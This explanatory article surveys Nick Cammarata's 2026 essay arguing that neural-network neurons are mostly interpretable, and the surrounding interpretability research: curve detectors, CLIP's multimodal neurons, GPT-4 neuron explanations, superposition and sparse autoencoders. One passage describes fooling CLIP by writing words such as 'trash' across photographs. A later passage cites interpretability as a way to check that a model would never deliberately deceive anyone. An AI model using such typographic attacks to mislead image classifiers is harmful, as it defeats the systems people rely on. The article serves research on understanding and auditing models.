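# "Neural Networks Are Already Clean": Nick Cammarata's argument that neural networks are more interpretable than believed

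## What did Nick Cammarata claim in October 2026?

On 15 October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that a person with good tools can look at the basic units of a neural network one at a time and usually understand what each of them does. Artificial neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI. Their behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are right, rather than from code written line by line. Most researchers have long believed that the resulting numbers are close to unreadable, and Cammarata argued that this belief rests largely on a mistake.

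Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that builds tools for looking inside AI models. Before that he worked at OpenAI, where he helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 gives the essay's publication date in *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026). The essay is nearly 26,000 words long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. Within four days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised it, and several interpretability researchers had objected sharply.

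Cammarata accurately describes the piece as "an informal research essay and working hypothesis". Its evidence deserves different amounts of trust because it includes experiments that others can repeat, his own reading of a great many neurons, and estimates he calls preliminary.

His employer, Goodfire, would also benefit if networks proved easier to understand than anyone thought. Its founder, Eric Ho, says in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that the company's purpose is to let people understand, edit and debug AI models. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion during the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's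 work during the talks. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire was one of four outside organizations that would evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards from within OpenAI.

None of this makes the argument wrong, and not all of the interest favours it. In its introduction to the interview with Ho, Sequoia credits his team with having "disentangled the mysterious phenomenon of superposition", a phenomenon Cammarata now thinks researchers misdiagnosed. Cammarata also did much of the work on models that anyone can download, so a sceptic need not rely on Goodfire's account of them.

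### A network small enough to read

The dispute is about what the parts of a network do, and a very small network can show what those parts are. For example, one might receive a two-by-two picture in which each pixel is either dark (1) or light (0). It must detect a vertical bar, which means one column is dark and the other is light.

Each neuron in this network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a fixed threshold. Its output, called its activation, is this total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose the first neuron has a weight of +1 for each of the two left pixels, −1 for each of the two right pixels, and a threshold of 1. A dark left column then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A single dark pixel on the left gives 1 − 1 = 0. A picture that is dark all over gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0. Of the sixteen possible pictures, only the one with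 a bar on the left produces an activation above zero.

A second neuron, with the plus and minus signs swapped, does the same for a bar on the right. The two neurons take the same pixels as input and together make up a layer. A third neuron, in the next layer, adds their activations, so it is active when there is a vertical bar on either side. Training sets the weights and thresholds, which then stay fixed while the activations change from picture to picture.

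A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "bar on the left" or "vertical bar". A circuit is a group of connected neurons or features that together carry out a computation. Here, the circuit consists of the two column neurons, the neuron that combines them and the weights in between. Each feature in this network has its own neuron, but a network could also represent a feature as a pattern of activations spread over hundreds of neurons. Much of the disagreement between Cammarata and his critics is about how often real networks do this.

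Language models use the same kind of arithmetic at a much larger scale. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through dozens of layers. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines a neuron in the usual way, as a hidden unit of an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. In many current models a neuron can output positive or negative numbers, and the two signs can have different roles, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls each one a pole.

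### What "black box" means when every weight is on file

The bar detector has ten weights, and anyone who reads them can work out what it does. A large language model has tens of billions or more. Its developers can look up any of them and can record every activation while the model answers a question. People still call such models black boxes. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) separates two complaints behind that phrase. The first is that people can't look inside the model, which is true of customers who send text to a company's server and get text back, but not of anyone who has the weights. The second is that people don't fully understand what they see when they do look, which is true of everyone, including the developers.

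Henry draws a comparison with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. Programmers face a similar difficulty with compiled software, where they have every instruction the machine will execute but none of the names or comments that would explain the purpose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a passage in which Elhage and colleagues drew the parallel with compiled software. They proposed to reverse engineer a trained model much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and it tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts and their connections.

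Reverse engineering requires parts that make sense on their own, and neurons are the obvious candidates. But many neurons seem to serve several unrelated functions. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The four-pixel network can show how a neuron might become polysemantic, or only appear to.

A new neuron has a weight of +2 for the top left pixel, +1 for the top right, +1 for the bottom left and −2 for the bottom right, with a threshold of 2. A dark left column gives an activation of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and so does a dark top row. A researcher looking for vertical and horizontal bars would conclude that the neuron has two separate jobs. But a third picture, with every pixel dark except the bottom right, gives the highest activation, 2. Those three dark pixels form a corner, so the neuron is a corner detector, and each bar is one arm of the corner.

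Before October 2026, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. On that account, unrelated features can share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so a search for what they have in common would find nothing. Cammarata thinks most real cases are more like the corner. We can't tell from the toy network who is right, but it does show how a neuron with a single rule can look like a jumble to someone who tries to explain it with the wrong concepts.

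### The five claims

The essay covers a lot of ground, from a 2014 image classifier to language models with trillions of parameters. Its argument comes down to five claims:

1. Researchers, Cammarata among them, misread the famous examples of tangled networks. One was a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The other was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to dissolve into a set of dog neurons.
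2. Early image models were messy for reasons that engineers can fix. The late layers of InceptionV1, the model in which both examples turned up, looked incoherent because of flaws in its architecture, and weak tools made them look worse.
3. Neurons grow by related steps. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization: a neuron starts from one pattern and sprouts offshoots, which sprout offshoots of their own. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all.
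4. Most neurons in current language models have one main job. His estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open model, is roughly 90 percent of neuron poles.
5. Researchers can study networks directly, without first training a second model to take them apart.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. The first two concern image models, and they could be correct even if the neurons in language models are tangled. Someone who still accepts the old reading of the cat-and-car neuron could also test the fourth claim on a modern language model and find that it holds. The misreadings matter mostly for the history. They explain how the field could have come to expect tangled neurons, and they remove one reason to expect them elsewhere, but they don't show that there are none.

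Cammarata's argument depends more on recursive generalization than on his other claims. Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which he does not deny, and he needs recursive generalization to explain why those things ended up together. If that explanation fails, much of what he calls order is still an unexplained mixture.

The fifth claim is partly advice about how to do research. Cammarata describes one method in which people examine a network's own neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them and run experiments to test their explanations. In another, they assume that the network holds a long list of hidden features and train a second model to extract them. This second model is usually a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. By his account, the field began with the first method and fell back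 on the other because networks seemed knotted. However, the second model only approximates the network, so the explanation also lacks anything that model leaves out or distorts. Cammarata grants that there may be no alternative if networks really are knotted.

The advice could still be unsound, though, even if most neurons are readable. Knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to know how thousands of them together produce an answer, and important computations might run through combinations that inspecting single neurons would not reveal. Cammarata, who claimed less than the headlines about the end of the black box, concedes part of this. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, he told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not reporting a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remained an open question.

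### What he means by "clean"

Cammarata calls a network clean if it has a coherent internal organization that people can read directly, whether or not each neuron does only one thing. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 explains this usage well in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Finding a neuron that stands for two concepts therefore doesn't refute the essay, though its title could easily lead readers to think so.

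A neuron can therefore respond to many things and still be clean. Cammarata reports that in a small image model, one neuron may cover many kinds of car, while in a larger version of the same model, several neurons divide the kinds between them. Both models count as clean because the kinds of car belong together and an observer can see why they share a neuron. Superposition instead predicts a knot, in which the network could have grouped its features in many other ways that were almost as good. The grouping it settled on is then nearly accidental, and a researcher who learns that a neuron responds to one thing learns almost nothing about what else it responds to.

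"Clean" has already picked up a second meaning. When inneratom-ai asked whether language models are "really clean", it tested how many neurons a model needs to keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. This measures sparsity, which affects how much work an explanation would take. But a model could use an enormous number of neurons for every token and still be clean by Cammarata's definition, as long as each neuron did something intelligible. A model that used very few neurons per token could pass the sparsity test even if all of them were arbitrary mixtures, which would fail his definition.

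Cammarata's definition leaves a lot to judgement, a weakness the stricter one-concept version lacks. He says that the share of neurons with one job depends on what the person counting regards as "one thing", and that the reason several things share a neuron matters more than the count. That seems right, but a determined person can usually find some connection between any two items after the fact, and a neuron with five jobs passes as clean if somebody finds a story that links all five. The claim has more substance if someone who knew half of what activates a neuron could predict the other half better than chance.

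## What had he and his colleagues found at OpenAI?

Much of the evidence that Cammarata now rejects comes from an attempt at OpenAI to read an image model neuron by neuron. Chris Olah began it in 2018 by trying to explain single neurons from their weights. Gabriel Goh extended the work, and Cammarata then applied it to larger and deeper circuits. In March 2020 the group introduced the project in Distill, an online journal. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared the project to early work with the microscope and asked what researchers would see if they spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections.

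Cammarata and his colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of features people can understand, each corresponding to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They took the format from Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

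The claim about features is consistent with both sides of the present dispute, because a direction can be a single neuron or a mixture of hundreds. The group usually found single neurons the most helpful to talk about. It admitted that the evidence that features are universal was thin. It had seen a couple of simple kinds of feature in several image models but had not yet made a careful comparison.

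Nearly all their examples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. It sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection, which include about a hundred dog breeds. The group built on Alex Mordvintsev's earlier exploration of the model's insides. The model's layers have names such as 3b and 4e, so "4e:55" means neuron 55 in layer 4e.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The group's most thorough study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges at a particular angle, and together they cover almost the full range of angles. Many researchers doubted at the time that neurons responded to anything a person could name, and some suspected that image models recognized little more than texture. The group chose curves because they are only slightly more complex than straight edges, which nearly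 everyone agreed networks detect.

They began with feature visualization, in which a program makes an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The program typically starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. With the four-pixel corner detector, it would darken the three pixels that have positive weights and lighten the fourth, and a corner would appear. The researcher doesn't have to guess what the neuron detects. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the method shows what causes the neuron to respond as well as what tends to accompany the response.

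For the curve neurons, the program produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for making images that differed from each other. If one of these neurons had responded about as strongly to something else, that should have appeared in some of the images. But feature visualization only shows what a neuron responds to most strongly, so it could miss a second, weaker response.

To look for one, the researchers used real photographs and focused on neuron 3b:379. They sampled images from across its full activation range, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and opposing curve, which meant a curve turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred angle. The labels matched the activations well. Clear curves produced the strongest activations,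 flat or slightly tilted curves produced weaker ones, and opposing curves pushed the neuron's total furthest below zero.

Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to the activation, and used feature visualization to draw those contributions. The drawings showed the curves in the photographs.

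They also drew their own curves, which let them change one property at a time. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded an angle into an arc. When they rotated an image, one neuron's activation fell as the next neuron in the family became more active.

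The weights show how the curve neurons detect curves. InceptionV1 applies the same neuron at every position in an image, and a curve neuron in layer 3b takes its input from a five-by-five grid of positions in the previous layer, which has simpler curve detectors. The weights from a simple detector with the same orientation are positive along an arc and close to zero or negative elsewhere on the grid, while those from a detector with the opposite orientation are negative along the arc. The neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one and subtracts evidence for pieces that bend the wrong way.

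In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by hand-setting the weights of a small network to follow the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and angles in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently.

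Even here, the account was incomplete. Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11 percent of cases, usually very weakly, and many of the images that activate it weakly contain no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each image by its activation, curves and imperfect curves made up only 55 percent of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling mistakes. They were partly right, since drawings of what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had stared at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also change the activation by several standard deviations.

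The group had expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. They thought that a researcher could usually see the main function of a family of neurons quickly, from feature visualizations and photographs, and that the extra months had mostly added detail. If they were right, and if most neurons were like these, it was conceivable that researchers could interpret a whole network this way.

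### The cat-and-car neuron and the car among the dogs

Some neurons looked confusing only at first. One family in the early layers puzzled the group until they saw that its neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Another neuron responds to dog heads whichever way they face. InceptionV1 has mirrored pathways for heads that face left and right, each of which suppresses the other, and this neuron combines them in a later layer. It responds to several kinds of picture, but they all show dog heads, so the group did not count it as polysemantic.

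Neuron 4e:55, by contrast, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The group considered whether these had something in common, perhaps because a cat's eyes resemble headlights. Feature visualization seemed to rule that out. It produced a coherent cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the shiny metal and corners of a car. If the neuron had been responding to two bright circles, there would have been no reason for whiskers to appear. The group concluded that the neuron detected two unrelated things, cats and cars.

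This was good evidence that the neuron was not responding to a single shared detail. It did not show how the neuron had come to respond to both, because the group studied the network only after training.

They saw neurons with several meanings as a serious obstacle to reading circuits. When two connected neurons each have one meaning, a researcher can tell from the weight between them how those meanings are related. If each neuron has five meanings, that single weight applies to 25 pairs of meanings, and nobody can consider any pair separately.

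The second troubling case, which Cammarata and Olah had found in 2019, suggested a reason polysemantic neurons exist. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The researchers expected a better car detector in the next layer, but the car neuron's strongest connections seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

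They were most struck that the network already had a neuron for cars alone and then appeared to mix cars back in with dogs. If it had never distinguished the two, the mixture could have been a simple failure to learn. Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons were "in some sense, deliberate", and they named the phenomenon superposition. They argued that a network could save neurons this way because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could still distinguish them.

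That was a lot to infer from one circuit. *Zoom In* showed that the car neuron connected to the dog neurons, but the argument also depended on a later layer recovering the car from them, and Cammarata now says that nothing does. In 2020 he and his colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a network, turning each polysemantic neuron into several pure features, or train networks without such neurons.

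### One neuron for Spider-Man

The group's next major finding was more encouraging. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, to photographs and comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider".

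InceptionV1 had no comparable neuron. Its neuron for human faces responded to photographs of faces, but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. The Spider-Man neuron was evidence that a single neuron could represent a subject rather than a particular look, and could respond to very different pictures for a reason anyone would recognize.

The researchers also checked a sample of 50 neurons near the end of CLIP's vision network. They judged 76 percent interpretable, plus or minus 12 percentage points. Another 18 percent were polysemantic, responding to several subjects that each made sense, and 6 percent remained unexplained. The sample was small and the sorting relied on judgement, but the result was hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons in deep layers are mostly unreadable.

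Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for the paper. About 650 of the study's images were for a neuron that responded to Donald Trump. More than 90 percent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to him. At weaker activations, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Its total was negative for rainbow flags and for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Cammarata found that negative values like these often made sense, even though CLIP turns them into zero before passing them on. He now counts a neuron's two poles separately.

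His labels also showed that a neuron can respond to different things at different strengths. The neuron that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana" activated most for African flags and country names, but its middling activations mostly followed the ethnicity of people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the images that activated it most would have missed this response to ethnicity, which was a large part of what the neuron did and matters to anyone worried about bias.

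Studying neurons also helped the group predict CLIP's mistakes. They noticed that a neuron for waste containers also responded to words such as "trash", so they wrote "trash" across 1,000 photographs of other things. CLIP then classified 95 percent of them as waste containers. They found another word, "shark", by trying out category names rather than by studying neurons, and it made CLIP classify 62 percent of the photographs as great white sharks.

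The researchers could not find a neuron for everything CLIP could recognize. It could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. But in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, the team reported that they could not find a San Francisco neuron or break the city down into simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. CLIP also represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons rather than a separate neuron for each person.

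Polysemantic neurons in CLIP responded to unrelated subjects whose names look or sound alike. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called these neurons "conjoined" and suggested that they might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. They allowed that the overlaps might also be coincidences, or might make superposition more efficient. Cammarata traces his idea of recursive generalization to this passage in their paper.

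### GPT-4 explains 307,200 neurons

Labelling images by hand for one neuron at a time is too slow to cover a large language model. Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain the neurons, and he showed that a simple version worked. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model with 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400 each).

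*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 short excerpts of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activations themselves. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. A separate copy of GPT-4 then received only this description and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token.

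The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. To score well, a description must let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its behaviour, which is a harder test than whether the description sounds right.

The score depends heavily on the choice of text. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. The team therefore also used a more lenient test, which mixed random excerpts with some that activated the neuron strongly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mixture had five excerpts of each kind.

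In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored badly. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of them as "not very interesting". Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the total. Cammarata writes in his essay that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the project's "most generous measure". That would be about 5,200 neurons, so he must be using a lower threshold. It was probably about 0.7, because Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that a score of 0.718 on the lenient test beats roughly 98.5 percent of the neurons.

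Even the high-scoring explanations were often inaccurate. Huang and colleagues tested 300 that had scored at least 0.8. When an explanation implied that a neuron would be active, the neuron was active 64 percent of the time, and the explanations missed half of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

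Huang and colleagues used an imaginary neuron to show how an explanation can get a perfect score although half of it is wrong. The neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The five excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly all contain "2000", and five random ones are very unlikely to contain "2001", so the score doesn't reflect the mistake. The researchers also swapped the activations of single neurons between sentences to see whether GPT-2 XL's answers would change as the explanations implied, and found no evidence that they did. The explanations could have been wrong, or many neurons could contribute to each answer, so that changing one makes little difference.

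These results don't settle whether the neurons themselves were tangled. A neuron could score low because it has several unrelated jobs, because its one job is hard to describe in a short phrase, or because the explainer is weak. OpenAI acknowledged that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Its method also described only the text that activated a neuron, not the neuron's effect on what came next. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might help predict a capital letter or count sentences, and GPT-4 could not distinguish between these from the text alone.

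Lee and colleagues gave the explainer the same excerpts in a simpler layout. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.10 to 0.12. With GPT-4, the layout made no significant difference. Clumsy prompts were therefore not the main problem, but the experiment could not rule out more basic faults in the method, such as showing the explainer only a neuron's strongest activations.

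The OpenAI team also tried explaining directions in a layer instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction, asked GPT-4 to explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. On the lenient test, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. The comparison favoured the directions because the team had adjusted them to score well but had not adjusted the neurons. Still, the result suggested that GPT-4 could explain parts of the network well if researchers chose the right parts. Huang and colleagues also suspected that the important structure lay in patterns spread over many neurons.

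## Why did researchers conclude that neurons were the wrong thing to study?

When GPT-4 explained so few of GPT-2 XL's neurons, researchers already had a theory, superposition, that could account for the result. The suspicion that neurons were the wrong thing to study was older still. A 2017 remark, quoted in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), described a neuron that responded to animal faces and car bodies, and concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". *Zoom In* later proposed superposition as the cause, based on one circuit. The idea still lacked a demonstration that training produces superposition and an explanation of why it would.

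Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) supplied both in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, where Olah had moved. They trained networks so small, on data so simple, that they knew in advance what every feature was and could see where the network represented each one.

### Three features on a flat page

A layer's activations can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. If the layer has two neurons, the space is a plane. A feature is a direction in this space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along its direction. Two features at right angles don't interfere with each other's readings, but a plane has room for only two such directions.

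Suppose a network puts three features on the page anyway, 120 degrees apart. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the matching coordinates of two directions and adding the results gives their overlap, which is −0.5 for every pair here. If only feature A is on, at strength 1, the point sits at (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Those two false readings are interference. A ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, removes them and leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

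With A and B both on, the point moves to (0.5, 0.87). A and B read 0.5 each and C reads −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network recovers the right features, but at half their true strength. If all three are on, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

How much this matters depends on how often the features are on together. If each is on 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together about 0.7 percent of the time. If each is on half the time, two or more are on together half the time, and the scheme is useless. Researchers call a feature sparse if it is rarely on, and sparse features can be packed together with little interference.

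A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, with only a slight overlap between any two of them.

### From dropping features to packing them

The toy model has two steps:

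*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

Here *x* is a list of *n* feature values, and the weights *W* squeeze it into a shorter list, *h*, with *m* numbers. The same weights, transposed, then try to recover the original list. The bias *b* is a constant added to each reading, and a negative bias works like the thresholds in the bar detector. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error on every feature, multiplied by that feature's importance *I*:

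*L* = Σ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

Elhage and colleagues first removed the ReLU. The network then kept the *m* most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. Without a ReLU, every pair of overlapping features adds a penalty that grows with the square of the overlap, so overlaps of −0.5 and +0.5 add the same penalty. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no penalty as long as only one feature is on.

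That changed the outcome when features were often absent. Given five features and two dimensions, the network still kept only the two most important features when all five were always on. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

In the simplest case, a network has two features to represent in one dimension. It can keep one and drop the other, or pack in both by giving them weights of 1 and −1, which causes errors only when both are on. Suppose the features matter equally and each is on with probability *p*. If the network drops a feature and always guesses its average value, the expected error is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. If it packs in both, the expected error is *p*²/3. The two errors are equal at *p* = 4/7, so packing is better whenever each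 feature is on less than about 57 percent of the time. At 5 percent, packing produces about a nineteenth as much error as dropping a feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind on features of varying sparsity and importance. A network could ignore a feature, give it its own dimension, or pack it into dimensions shared with other features. The switch between these outcomes was abrupt as sparsity and importance changed. They compared it to a phase change, like water freezing.

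They also showed that a network can compute with packed features as well as store them. They trained a layer of 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each one needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were common, each neuron responded to a single feature. As the features became sparser, a few neurons began responding to several features, and eventually all of them did.

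Many neurons fell in between, with one main feature that had a large weight and some others with small weights. Their strongest activations looked clean and their weaker ones did not, a pattern researchers also often see in language models. This complicates Cammarata's case, because superposition predicts such neurons under moderate pressure. Distinguishing his account from the superposition account requires checking whether the weaker features are related to the main one.

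Elhage and colleagues built the toy model to have more useful features than dimensions, and made the features sparse and, in most experiments, independent. They showed what training does only under those conditions, and said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". As supporting evidence, they noted that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features should be more specific and therefore rarer. This pattern fits their account, but it also fits Cammarata's explanation that the later layers themselves are faulty.

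### Three claims that travel together

People who say that a network is "in superposition" may mean that many of its neurons are polysemantic, that it represents more features than it has dimensions, or that the features sharing a neuron are unrelated. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, two neurons can represent two features as directions at right angles to each other. If those directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, but a later layer can still recover both perfectly.

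Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found another reason that neurons end up as mixtures. They tried to train language models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still mixtures. They explained why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes in architecture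 would not produce language models made entirely of single-purpose neurons.

If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, but the theory doesn't determine how many neurons do. Most neurons could represent common, important features, while the rare features share the few that remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account, similarly describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and says that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A high share of readable neurons, such as Cammarata's 90 percent, is therefore compatible with many features being in superposition.

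The claim that groupings are arbitrary has the weakest support, and the toy model partly contradicts it. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occurred together, and the networks tended to place these in opposite directions along the same line. The networks placed features that always occurred together at right angles, or side by side if there was no room. The groupings therefore depended on which features occurred together, not on what the features meant.

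Cammarata says that, under superposition, you learn almost nothing from which features a neuron groups together. That goes further than the published theory, in which grouped features should seldom occur together. He could reply that the difference hardly matters in practice, because this rule excludes very few pairs of rare features.

It can be hard to decide whether a neuron is clean. Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that responded to a mixture of languages other than English. They regarded this as a sensible use of superposition, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once. But "foreign text" is also a reasonable concept, so someone using Cammarata's definition could call the neuron clean. Another neuron in the same model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and nobody has offered a comparable label for that mixture.

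### A second model to unpack the first

Elhage and colleagues thought superposition mattered for safety. They wanted to list all of a model's features to establish that it would never deliberately deceive anyone, and a list of neurons isn't enough for this when a model has superposition. Bricken and colleagues had given up on building models without superposition, so they took an ordinary model and tried to find the feature directions after training.

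For this, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes in the activations of a layer, *x*, and calculates a strength *fᵢ* for each entry in its dictionary, most of which should be zero. Each entry has a direction *dᵢ*. The SAE multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant, to produce a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts the strengths and the directions together to minimize

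‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the entries the SAE uses, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. If λ is too low, the SAE uses too many entries at once to explain anything. If it is too high, the SAE leaves out much of what the layer was doing.

The three features on the flat page show why the penalty is needed. Their directions cancel out when added in equal amounts, so an SAE that had learned them could describe the point (1, 0) exactly as either one unit of A, or two units of A plus one each of B and C. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which is the correct one. The method assumes that the true description is usually the sparsest.

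Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, but they don't specify which features it should find. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, training each on activations from eight billion tokens, and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the entry was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was most active. Switching the entry off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The researchers found no neuron like it, and the closest match was the one for foreign languages. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, its SAE had a nearly identical entry.

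They also compared typical SAE features with typical neurons. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from across the full range of activations, not only the strongest. Each score reflected how confident he was in an explanation of the unit, and how well the explanation fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, out of a maximum that Cammarata gives as 14. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what the unit did.

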